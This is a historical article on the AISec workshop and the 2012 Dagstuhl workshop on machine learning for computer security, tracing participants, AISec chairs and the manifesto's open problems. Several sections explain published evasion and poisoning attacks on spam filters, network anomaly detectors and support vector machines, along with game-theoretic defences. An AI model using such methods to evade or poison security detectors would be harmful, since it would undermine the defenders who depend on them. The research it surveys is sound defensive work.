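# The AISec community and the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop on machine learning for computer security

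## What was the AISec community, and what did it know about attacks on machine learning by 2012?

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a yearly research meeting about using machine learning to protect computers and protecting machine learning from attackers. It has met since 2008 alongside CCS, the computer security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In September 2012, 29 researchers, including several who ran AISec, met to discuss the same subjects at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. The workshop's organizers published a manifesto of open problems in 2013. By then, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them was called adversarial machine learning, and researchers had been running experiments for most of a decade, many of them on spam filters and network monitors.

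### Why security turned to learned detectors

Detectors of spam, malware and network intrusion classify each item they receive as harmful or harmless. Older intrusion detectors used rules written by experts, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that such rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. A learning system instead uses examples of traffic labelled normal or hostile to find a function that separates the two, and that function may flag an attack for which nobody has written a rule. Attackers had also acquired tools that generate new variants automatically, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives as a reason for the wide adoption of learning in security. Chan and Lippmann (2006), introducing a journal's special topic on machine learning for computer security, already counted two edited books and two research workshops on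 the subject.

The usual case for trusting a learned detector assumes stationarity, meaning that the data it is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. If that holds, a function that makes few mistakes on the training examples should make few mistakes later. Real data often drift, and an attacker who controls some of the data can break the assumption on purpose. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) called learning when stationarity fails the crux of "secure learning", their term for learning that performs well against an adversary. Methods for tracking gradual drift allow for change over time, but they do not solve this problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that a spammer's changes depend on the filter, so installing a new filter changes the spam it will receive.

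### Evasion

A spam filter might give each word a weight and block any mail whose weights add up to more than 0. Suppose "free" has weight +3 and "winner" +2, while "meeting", "agenda" and "report" have −2 each. The filter blocks a mail containing the first two words, which scores 5. If the spammer adds the other three words below the sales pitch, the score falls to −1 and the mail passes. In an evasion attack like this one, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself.

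The toy example is close to naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter at the time, which amounts to a list of weights and a threshold. A word's weight is the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A word found in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 20, or about +3.

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between a spammer and such a filter as a game. The spammer gains something from each spam message that gets through, loses something with each change to a message, and looks for the changes that bring the score under the threshold with the smallest loss. They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. They then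 built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best move by including the chance that an innocent-looking message is a disguised version of a more obvious spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

That recovery was achieved under assumptions that favored the filter, which was given the spammer's exact costs and options, while the spammer assumed that the filter did not account for attacks. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became useful again.

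The spammer in this game also knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek rejected that assumption as unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker knows which features the filter uses but not their weights, and can only submit test messages and see whether they pass. For linear filters, they proved that a manageable number of tests (polynomial in the size of the problem) is enough to find a message that passes with close to the smallest possible change. If each feature is the presence or absence of a word, and all changes count equally, the attacker can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This holds even though working out which words matter to the filter can be computationally intractable.

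In practice, the attacker starts with a message near the filter's threshold. In the toy filter, a mail reading "free meeting" scores +1 and is only just blocked. Adding "agenda" gets it through but adding "winner" does not, so "agenda" is a good word for the spammer. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tried this kind of probing on two filters trained with about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Thirty well-chosen words got half of the previously blocked spam past either filter. Attackers who could not probe had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words backfired because spam was already full of them, but words that were common in news articles or old Usenet postings and rare in spam worked well. With the right source, 150 or fewer of these words got half the blocked spam through. The more accurate filter missed 31% fewer spam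 messages in normal use, but it also had far more extreme negative weights, which Lowd and Meek took as a sign that it was more exposed to attack. Frequent retraining helped in their preliminary tests.

Biggio and Roli, writing after attacks on deep networks had made the subject famous, date the field's first work to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. The date fits the spam-filter research, but other work on evasion came slightly earlier. The 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues includes "mimicry" attacks from 2002, in which researchers rewrote working exploits so that their sequences of system calls looked normal to an intrusion detector.

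### Poisoning

Many detectors retrain on the data they receive, which gives an attacker another way to attack them. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the resulting model is wrong. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The first message sent isn't a sales pitch, so it may enter the training set as legitimate mail. Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words treats them as identical, and after retraining it is more likely to let the sales pitch through.

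An attacker can also try to make a filter block legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a freely available spam filter, using emails that contain an entire dictionary. SpamBayes trains on these emails as spam, which slightly raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary. It then starts blocking legitimate mail, until the user gives up and turns it off. The attack worked even when these emails made up only a small percentage of a 10,000-message training set. Most of the effect came from rare words. SpamBayes had seen each rare word only a few times, so a handful of attack emails could shift that word's score. Any one rare word seldom comes up again, but an ordinary email is likely to contain several.

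The same researchers poisoned a detector that monitored traffic volumes on the 54 links of the Abilene backbone network and learned which patterns of variation were normal. Their simulated attacker sent junk traffic along the route of a planned denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target), so that the detector would treat large swings on that route as normal. When the junk raised average link traffic by 10%, the detector missed 28% of later attacks, up from 3.67%. An attacker could also start with very little junk and add more each week, and the detector, retrained weekly, would gradually adjust to it. Huang and colleagues call this "boiling frog" poisoning.

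In 1993, well before any of these experiments, Michael Kearns and Ming Li considered an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. They proved, as Barreno and colleagues report, that such an attacker can in general stop a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). That fraction is about 9% for a target error of 10% and just under 1% for a target of 1%, so an attacker needs to control less of the data when the detector has to be more accurate. The result applies within one formal model of learning, and not every practical system fits that model.

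### The Berkeley taxonomy

By the mid-2000s there were many attacks on machine learning but no common way to compare them. The Berkeley group around Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar proposed one in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and refined it over the next five years. Their framework describes an attack along three axes.

Influence describes what the attacker can manipulate. A *causative* attack, now more often called poisoning, alters the training data. An *exploratory* attack, now more often called evasion, leaves training alone and works through the inputs to a finished model. Violation describes the harm done. An attack on *integrity* gets something harmful past the detector, and an attack on *availability* causes so many errors, usually by blocking harmless items, that the system becomes useless. Specificity ranges from *targeted* attacks, on one message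 or a few, to *indiscriminate* attacks, which aim for any error at all. Together, these properties give eight classes of attack. The spam examples below come from the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail made from the words of a coming spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam pass | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
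| **Exploratory** | Disguise a spam with synonyms or altered headers until it passes | Put the victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

The last of these hardly concerns learning, and Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of that kind on learning components. They suspected that an attacker who wants to cause a denial of service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as another type of violation, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information about its training data or users.

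The taxonomy also required researchers to state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Huang and colleagues argued that designers should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They based this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. It is more reasonable to expect the training data to stay secret, but only in part, since a spammer can always contribute some of it by sending mail. They also warned that analysing only an attacker who knows everything may be too pessimistic, because such an attacker can defeat almost any design.

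Defences were much less developed. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed penalizing overly complex models, which leaves an attacker less to exploit, and randomizing the exact position of the boundary between harmful and harmless. They called these proposals speculative. Four years later the group could point to tested ideas from others, such as classifiers that keep working when an attacker deletes their most informative features. It still called the work on defences tentative, and it expected every defence to involve a trade-off, because a method hardened against the worst case will generally do less well on average.

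### From a NIPS workshop to AISec

The people who worked on these problems belonged to two fields with separate conferences. A 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was meant to bring them together. According to the abstract of *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, its purpose was to find out whether different security applications had problems and solutions in common, and whether machine learning could work well against adversaries at all. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, edited by Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann, followed in 2010 and included the full version of the Berkeley taxonomy.

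AISec gave researchers on the subject a regular place to meet. The first workshop was held on 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, and Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited its proceedings. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists nine papers and two keynotes in the *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (2008). The topics ranged from captchas and privacy settings to online reputation and computer worms. The Berkeley group contributed a position paper, *Open problems in the security of learning*, and Laskov co-wrote a paper on anomaly detection.

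ACM (2009) said the new workshop aimed to bring the security and AI communities into closer collaboration, which it considered the best route to the security and privacy benefits of "today's ubiquitous information". The workshop stayed small, drawing 15 to 24 submissions a year from 2008 to 2012 and accepting nine or ten. Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, reported 18 submissions for the 2011 meeting in Chicago, from which the committee accepted seven research papers and three position papers. Most of the ten applied AI to a security task, such as spotting malicious web pages or sorting malware. Attacks on learning were a minority interest at AISec, but they were a persistent topic and had a prominent place in the program. Tygar gave a keynote on them in 2010, and the invited paper of 2011 grew out of it.

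*Adversarial Machine Learning*, that invited paper by Huang and colleagues, set out the taxonomy, the SpamBayes and Abilene attacks and the threat-modelling advice in 16 pages. *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, a six-page position paper by Blaine Nelson, Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov, was another 2011 contribution by researchers who would go to Dagstuhl a year later. dblp lists it in the *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). By 2011, Nelson had moved from Berkeley to the University of Tübingen, and Biggio worked at the University of Cagliari in Italy.

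### Poisoning a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the same three researchers attacked a widely used type of classifier (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. A limited number of training points, those near or beyond the margin, determine where the boundary lies, so an attacker can move it by adding a single well-placed point to the training data.

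To find such a point, the attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other. The attacker calculates how a small move of the point would change the boundary, shifts the point in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss on a separate validation set, retrains, and repeats until the gain is negligible. The calculation works because the solution changes smoothly as the point moves, as long as no training point switches roles (for instance, from lying on the margin to lying safely behind it). The search can stop at a local peak instead of the worst possible point, but in the experiments the loss at these peaks was still high.

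Biggio and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, in the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0, with 100 images for training and 500 for validation. One poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a randomly mislabelled image did. In the poisoned images, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 had straightened, so the digit looked more like a 1.

These figures come from individual example runs. Over repeated runs, the error rose steadily as the attacker added more poisoned points, but the results varied a good deal. The researchers attributed this variation to the small data sets. The attacker in the experiment chose the label of the poisoned image and knew the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues conceded that such knowledge is generally unrealistic and presented their analysis as a worst case, but said a real attacker could use a substitute data set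 drawn from the same source.

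## Who met at Dagstuhl in September 2012, and how closely were they tied to AISec?

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who published the attack on support vector machines in 2012, all went to Schloss Dagstuhl that September for a Perspectives Workshop. Dagstuhl mostly hosts research seminars, for which it invites a few dozen people to live at the centre for about a week and talk. A Perspectives Workshop has the same format, but its participants also take stock of a field, and the organizers then publish a manifesto on what the field needs. The manifesto from this workshop appeared in *Dagstuhl Manifestos, Volume 3* (2013).

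### The organizers and their guests

The workshop ran from 9 to 14 September 2012. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) names four organizers: Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Pavel Laskov of Tübingen and Fabio Roli of Cagliari. Blaine Nelson, by then Laskov's colleague, was the coordinator.

Ten of the 29 participants came from those three universities. Galina Schwartz came with Joseph and Tygar from Berkeley, Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Giorgio Giacinto came with Roli from Cagliari, and Nedim Šrndić came with Laskov and Nelson from Tübingen. Benjamin Rubinstein, a former Berkeley student, came from Microsoft. He, Joseph, Tygar and Nelson were four of the five people who wrote the Berkeley group's 2011 survey.

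Two other guests had long records in the field. Daniel Lowd, by then at the University of Oregon, had shown with Meek how a spammer could probe a filter for good words. Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory had co-edited the journal collections of 2006 and 2010. Konrad Rieck of Göttingen had long worked with Laskov, one of the organizers. *Publications by Konrad Rieck* lists their joint papers on intrusion detection from 2005 onwards. Rieck had also contributed to an earlier Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop, on network attacks, in 2008.

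Others brought methods or problems from neighbouring areas. Tobias Scheffer of Potsdam and Michael Brückner, who had moved to the music service SoundCloud, studied learning as a game between a model's designer and an adversary. Felix Freiling and Viviane Zwanger of Erlangen worked on digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers. Rachel Greenstadt of Drexel University studied how to identify an author from writing style.

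Only four of the 29 people on the list came from industry or government: Rubinstein, Brückner, Nathan Ratliff of Google, and Robert Krawczyk of the BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security. Lippmann, whose laboratory does research for the US government, could be counted as a fifth. The working group on how security practitioners used machine learning, one of three, therefore had to get most of its evidence from academics.

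### What they talked about

The program had 22 invited talks, which Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) group under ten subjects in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*. The talks covered a wider range than the evasion and poisoning experiments of the previous decade.

Some of the subjects grew directly out of those experiments. Data sanitization means finding and removing poisoned examples before a model trains on them. Security evaluation metrics measure how a detector performs under attack, which its accuracy on ordinary data does not show. Game-theoretic learning was Scheffer and Brückner's field.

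In collective classification, a system labels connected items together instead of one at a time. For example, if a web page links to several known scam pages, those links count as evidence against it. An attacker can then change an item's label by altering the items connected to it. Detecting adversarial advertisements is the spam problem in a new setting, since a dishonest advertiser whose ad is rejected can alter it and submit it again. Other talks covered privacy-preserving learning, which limits what a model or its training process reveals about the people in the data.

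Digital forensics and authorship identification use machine learning after the event to establish what happened on a machine or who wrote a text. They raise the same difficulty as spam filtering, because a suspect who knows the method can plant misleading traces or imitate another writer. In learning for offensive security, the attacker, rather than the defender, uses machine learning.

There were three working groups, one on the use of learning in computer security, one on secure learning, and one on future applications. Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) drew on these sessions, the talks and informal discussion for the manifesto, which they published under the same title as the workshop report.

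### The press coverage

The workshop got a fair amount of attention in Germany for a meeting of 29 specialists. Schloss Dagstuhl issued a press release on how computers learn to defend themselves against hackers, and lists five items of coverage. The trade magazine *Elektronik Praxis* announced the meeting on 5 September. The regional radio station SR2 broadcast an interview with Laskov about "self-learning software" on 12 September, during the workshop.

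The other three items were by the journalist Peter Welchering. The national radio station Deutschlandfunk broadcast the first, *Der Computer schlägt zurück* ("The computer strikes back"), on 15 September. Its subtitle suggested that self-learning software could protect against cyberattacks. The website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published the second on 23 November, under a headline about computers getting smarter with every attack. SWR2 broadcast the third, about intelligent virus protection, on 1 December.

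All of these headlines present machine learning as a defence. The organizers' description of the workshop gave equal weight to the risk that an adversary can manipulate a system that learns. Headlines are weak evidence of what an article or broadcast covered, but they suggest which half of the subject editors expected the public to care about in 2012.

### Counting the AISec chairs

AISec, by then in its fifth year, had much the same purpose as the Dagstuhl workshop. Its 2012 chairs, Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein, called it the "premier venue" for the combination of security applications, algorithms and theory in *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2012)*. Many of the same people ran both meetings.

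The best continuous record of AISec's leadership is the list of proceedings editors in dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, but in several years the editors seem to include officers of the parent conference, CCS. The editors listed for 2012 are Ting Yu, V. N. Venkatakrishnan and Apu Kapadia. However, Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein (2012) wrote the workshop's own two-page summary, *Fifth ACM workshop on artificial intelligence and security (AISec 2012)*, and those three are counted as that year's chairs in the table.

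| AISec | Chairs who were at Dagstuhl in 2012 |
|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | None |
| 2010 | Greenstadt |
| 2011 | Cárdenas, Greenstadt, Rubinstein |
| 2012 | Cárdenas, Nelson, Rubinstein |
| 2013 | Dimitrakakis, Nelson |
| 2014 | Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa, Rubinstein |
| 2015 | Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa |
| 2016 | Mitrokotsa |
| 2017–2019 | Biggio |

Seven of the 29 participants thus chaired AISec at some point, and at least one of them chaired it every year from 2010 to 2019. The three not yet introduced are Alvaro Cárdenas of the University of Texas at Dallas, and Christos Dimitrakakis and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, both then at EPFL in Lausanne.

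Only part of that overlap existed when the group met. Greenstadt, Cárdenas and Rubinstein had already chaired AISec, and Nelson was about to. All three chairs of the 2012 edition had been at Dagstuhl; it took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 19 October, five weeks after the Dagstuhl workshop ended. Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Biggio became chairs later.

People also became AISec chairs without going to Dagstuhl, so attending may not explain why those three did. David Freeman and Arunesh Sinha each had a paper at AISec in 2013, according to dblp's *6th AISec@CCS 2013* (2013). Sinha was an editor of the proceedings from 2015 to 2017 and Freeman from 2016 to 2018, and neither was on the Dagstuhl list. In a field this small, active researchers were likely to end up running its main workshop whether or not they had gone to Dagstuhl.

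None of the four Dagstuhl organizers, however, is listed as an AISec editor in any year. These senior professors wrote most of the 2012 workshop's manifesto and took part in AISec as authors and speakers, but people from their groups and from elsewhere ran AISec. Nelson was the only person with a leading role in both AISec and the Dagstuhl workshop.

### Authors, and participants with no visible tie

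At least nine of the participants had published or spoken at AISec before September 2012. Four had co-written the 2011 survey, and Laskov had been an AISec author since the first edition. Rieck had co-written a 2009 paper on active learning, in which an expert labels the examples a detector would learn most from. The 2011 proceedings, as listed by researchr (2011), also include a position paper that Biggio wrote with Nelson and Laskov, and a paper that Giacinto and Roli co-wrote on what computer forensics could learn from machine learning in security.

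Including Greenstadt and Cárdenas, both former chairs, 11 of the 29 participants had a tie to AISec when they arrived at Dagstuhl. Over the longer period, the count rises to 13 with Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa.

The overlap appeared again five weeks later, at AISec 2012. dblp's *5th AISec@CCS 2012* (2012) lists ten papers, and Dagstuhl participants co-wrote four of them. Rieck co-wrote three, two on malicious JavaScript and one on honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers so that defenders can study them). Joseph and Tygar helped write the fourth, on comment spam. These papers must have been finished before the Dagstuhl workshop, so they show that the two meetings drew on some of the same people, but not that either meeting influenced the other.

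The remaining 16 participants never edited the AISec proceedings and had no paper in the 2012 program. Some of them may have published there in other years. Fumera, Šrndić and Schwartz came from groups that did, and Lowd and Lippmann were established in the subject through other venues. That leaves 11 people who came from further away:

- Brückner and Scheffer, from game-theoretic learning
- Freiling and Zwanger, from forensics
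- Ratliff and Krawczyk, from Google and the BSI
- Christian Bockermann (Dortmund), Sasa Mrdovic (Sarajevo), Massimiliano Raciti (Linköping), Radu State (Luxembourg) and Patrick Chan (South China University of Technology, and a different Chan from Lippmann's co-editor of 2006)

AISec's active members organized the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop and made up a large minority of its participants, but the organizers also invited many people from outside that group. Calling the workshop a meeting of the AISec community is therefore too narrow a description of who attended, although it fits who led it.

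### Rieck's keynote and later collaborations

The next AISec, in Berlin on 4 November 2013, had even closer ties to Dagstuhl. Nelson and Dimitrakakis were among its chairs, and Rieck gave the keynote, *Off the beaten path: machine learning for offensive security* (Rieck, 2013). Rieck had been at Dagstuhl, where learning for offensive security was a subject, so the keynote probably built on a talk given there.

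Rieck had been working on one form of the idea since at least 2011. "Vulnerability extrapolation" starts from a known flaw in a program and uses learning to find similar code elsewhere in it, and an analyst then examines the closest matches. The results can help an attacker break in or a developer repair the program, so "offensive" describes the technique more than its purpose. At the 2013 CCS conference, Rieck and four colleagues presented a related method for finding missing security checks.

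Research on the keynote's theme continued after the workshop. A 2014 paper by Rieck's group on finding vulnerabilities with graphs of source code won a test-of-time award at a leading security conference. The European Union later funded a project with nearly the same title as the keynote, and CORDIS's *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security* includes papers by Rieck among its results. However, this line of work began before September 2012, so Dagstuhl can at most have given it an early audience.

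New partnerships are a more likely effect of the workshop. Rieck's publication list has no paper with anyone from Cagliari before 2014. That year Rieck, Biggio, Giacinto, Roli and three others presented an AISec paper on poisoning systems that sort malware into families by its behaviour. Rieck's first joint work with Greenstadt, a method for identifying programmers from their compiled programs, followed in 2015. In both cases, people who had spent a week together at Dagstuhl combined their specialities within three years. They might also have met at other conferences, so the dates alone don't show how the collaborations began.

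### AISec since 2020

No participant in the 2012 workshop has appeared among AISec's known chairs since Biggio's last term in 2019. The 2020 proceedings list Jay Ligatti and Xinming Ou, who again seem to have been officers of CCS. Nicholas Carlini, who had served with Biggio in 2019, returned as an editor in 2021 with Ambra Demontis and Yizheng Chen. Carlini also organized Schloss Dagstuhl's seminar *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) with Biggio, Laskov and Rieck. Demontis served again in 2022, with Xinyun Chen and Florian Tramèr. Maura Pintor replaced Demontis in 2023, and Matthew Jagielski replaced Tramèr in 2024. Pintor, Jagielski and Ruoxi Jia wrote the summary of the 2025 edition, which rankdblp (2025) lists.

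The University of Cagliari, home to one of the three groups behind the Dagstuhl workshop, supplied a chair for every edition of AISec from 2017 to 2025, with the possible exception of 2020. Its chairs were Biggio, who served for three years, Demontis and Pintor.

A few of the 2012 participants have also stayed active at AISec in other roles. The program of AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) lists Laskov and Rieck as reviewers and includes a paper Rubinstein co-wrote on using rounding errors in computer arithmetic to defeat certificates of robustness. Laskov and Rieck reviewed again for the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025).

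The latest AISec workshop met in The Hague on 15 November 2026, with Rieck on the program committee and a co-author of three papers. AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) lists 15 papers on AI for security in the morning and 24 on the security of AI in the afternoon, a division much like that between the first two Dagstuhl working groups. Attacks on learning systems and defences against them, a minority interest at AISec in 2011, were now part of the larger session.

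## What did the manifesto say was still unsolved?

The manifesto argues that systems had become too complex for designers to get the security and reliability they wanted from fixed mechanisms alone. Designers were therefore turning to learning, and adversaries were changing their behaviour in response. Few learning methods had been proven to withstand this. In the abstract published with the manifesto, the organizers sort the open problems into three groups, which match the workshop's working groups: established uses of learning in security, questions of method in secure learning, and applications outside security where people may still want to mislead the system.

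### Detectors that practitioners would trust

The manifesto begins with attack detection and the analysis of malicious software. Researchers had been building machine-learning detectors for these tasks for years, but people were reluctant to use them in working security systems. The workshop participants returned to this problem throughout the week. They thought learning methods needed to be more transparent and easier to interpret before people would trust them.

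An analyst can read a handwritten rule to see why it raised an alarm, but a learned detector may supply only a score. Most of the detector's alarms may also be false. Suppose a network produces 100,000 events a day, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The analyst gets about 1,010 alarms a day, only 10 of them real. If the alarms come without reasons, the analyst has to investigate each one from scratch or start ignoring them.

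Some models are easy to explain. A spam filter that adds up word weights can show which words pushed a message over the threshold. A support vector machine often compares an item with stored training examples in a transformed space, so it has no such list of words to show. Explanations also carry a risk, because a list of word weights is what Lowd and Meek's spammer had to work out by probing. A designer who gives explanations to the analyst has to keep them from the attacker. The organizers of Dagstuhl's 2022 seminar still considered using explanations to assess a learning system's security an open problem.

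Many participants also asked how human operators could take part in the learning process to guide it, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences. Rieck (2011), in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, had already described security as a cycle of prevention, detection and analysis with a human at its centre, and asked whether defenders should automate more of it now that attackers were automating their attacks.

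An operator who checked the training data could have stopped some of the attacks known by 2012. Anyone who looked through the new training mail for SpamBayes would have noticed messages containing an entire dictionary. The "boiling frog" attack on the Abilene network would have been much harder to spot, since the junk traffic grew only slightly from week to week. Operators also have too little time to check everything, which is a large part of why defenders wanted machine learning. In *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2022), Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues still found deployment at an early stage, though distrust was not the only obstacle.

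### Training against an adversary

The second group of problems concerns secure learning itself, and participants discussed how to build the adversary into the learning problem. Ordinary training looks for model parameters *w* that make the loss L(w, x, y) small. Here *x* is an example, *y* is its correct label, and the loss measures how badly the model does on it. To prepare for evasion, a designer can train against the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

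min over w of max over allowed changes δ of L(w, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is the most damage the attacker can do to a fixed model with an allowed change. The learner solves the outer minimization by choosing the model for which this worst-case damage is smallest. The threat model defines which changes are allowed, such as adding up to 20 words or slightly adjusting each measurement. Poisoning reverses the order of moves, since the attacker alters the data before the learner trains on them.

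Several groups had worked on versions of this problem before 2012. One early method, by Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, let each training example move anywhere inside a box around its original position and minimized the loss at the worst point in the box. Other methods let the adversary delete features.

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who were both at Dagstuhl, doubted that a learner should always plan for the worst case. The formula treats the learner's loss as the attacker's gain, but they pointed out in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) that the two sides' aims are not always exact opposites. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. A learner that prepares for the greatest possible damage may be preparing for something no profit-seeking attacker would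 do.

An invented example shows the difference. An email provider can choose a strict or a lenient filter. A spammer can send plain spam, disguise it with little effort, or rewrite every message by hand so that it passes either filter. The first number in each cell is the provider's loss from delivered spam and blocked legitimate mail. The second is the spammer's loss from blocked spam and effort spent.

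| | Plain | Disguised | Rewritten by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter** | 2, 7 | 3, 8 | 9, 10 |
| **Lenient filter** | 1, 6 | 6, 3 | 7, 10 |

A provider that follows the min-max formula picks the lenient filter, because the worst number in its row is 7, compared with 9 for the strict filter. Both numbers assume that the spammer rewrites messages by hand, which is always the spammer's most expensive option. A sensible spammer would disguise the messages if the filter were lenient, which would cost the provider 6, and send plain spam if it were strict, which would cost the provider only 2.

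### Who moves first

The provider can count on that cost of 2 only if it commits to the strict filter and the spammer sees this before choosing. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower observes the move and responds. In a Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's move, and the solution is a pair of choices that neither side would change alone. The table has no such pair unless the players randomize. If the spammer sends plain spam, the provider prefers the lenient filter. The spammer then switches to disguise, the provider returns to the strict filter, and the spammer returns to plain spam. Dalvi and colleagues saw similar cycling when they ran their word-adding game for many rounds.

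Brückner and Scheffer worked on both kinds of game, starting with the simultaneous one. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), published in the month of the Dagstuhl workshop, gives four conditions that must hold before a learner can reasonably expect the adversary to play a Nash equilibrium. Both sides must move simultaneously, know each other's costs and options, and act rationally to keep their own costs down, and there must be exactly one equilibrium. If there are two and each side aims for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

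The last condition was harder to establish than it first seemed. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, later found a flaw in the proof. The proof split a matrix of second derivatives into a sum of two matrices and showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, but the sum need not have this property. The 2012 paper replaced the theorem with a corrected one. The paper first shows that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties on each side's choices are strongly convex, and the sets of possible choices are convex, closed and bounded. It then adds conditions that rule out a second equilibrium.

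In the Stackelberg version of 2011, the learner commits to a model and the adversary sees it before changing the data. To choose a model, the learner has to work out the adversary's best response to every model it might choose, which puts one optimization problem inside another. Such problems are NP-hard (no known method solves every large case efficiently) even when all the objectives and constraints are linear.

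Brückner and Scheffer found a more manageable case, in which the adversary can move examples anywhere in the feature space at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. The adversary's best response is then to shift each example *x* to x + τw, where w is the model's weight vector. The learner has to track only one number τ per example, which is larger when the adversary gains more from changing the score and smaller when changes cost more. Standard solvers can then find a locally optimal model, though it may not be the best one overall. Free movement is a strong assumption for email, since a spammer can't add a fraction of a word.

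The right game model depends on what the attacker can find out. A spammer who can probe a filter before sending a campaign is closer to a Stackelberg follower. Brückner and colleagues thought it was usually pessimistic to assume that the attacker fully knows the learner's model, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish their defences in detail. They thought a series of simultaneous games was a better fit when the learner keeps retraining on the adversary's latest actions.

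The Dagstuhl participants hoped that game-theoretic design would provide security guarantees, but these hold only if the assumptions about the attacker are correct. In the table, the strict filter has a cost of 2 against a spammer who minimizes costs and 9 against one who rewrites everything out of spite. The lenient filter's cost is never more than 7, whatever the spammer does. The min-max formula may therefore be worth using, despite its pessimism, for a system that faces saboteurs as well as spammers who are in it for profit.

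### A security objective and a way to measure it

The participants wanted a proper characterization of a security objective for learning, because no one can prove or test that a learning system is secure without first defining what "secure" means for it. For example, an email provider might want to block 95% of spam even after a spammer adds any 20 words to each message, or to make each delivered spam so expensive that spamming is no longer profitable. A filter could meet either aim and fail the other. A filter that blocked all mail would meet both, so the objective also needs a limit on the harm to legitimate users.

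They also wanted benchmarks for assessing an algorithm's security. Machine learning researchers usually compare methods on a fixed collection of test examples, which works when the examples don't depend on the method, but an attacker adapts examples to the method being used. The ordinary filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested missed every spam message once the spammer adapted to it. Storing those altered messages as a test set would not show whether a new filter was secure, because it might block all of them and still miss messages altered to evade it.

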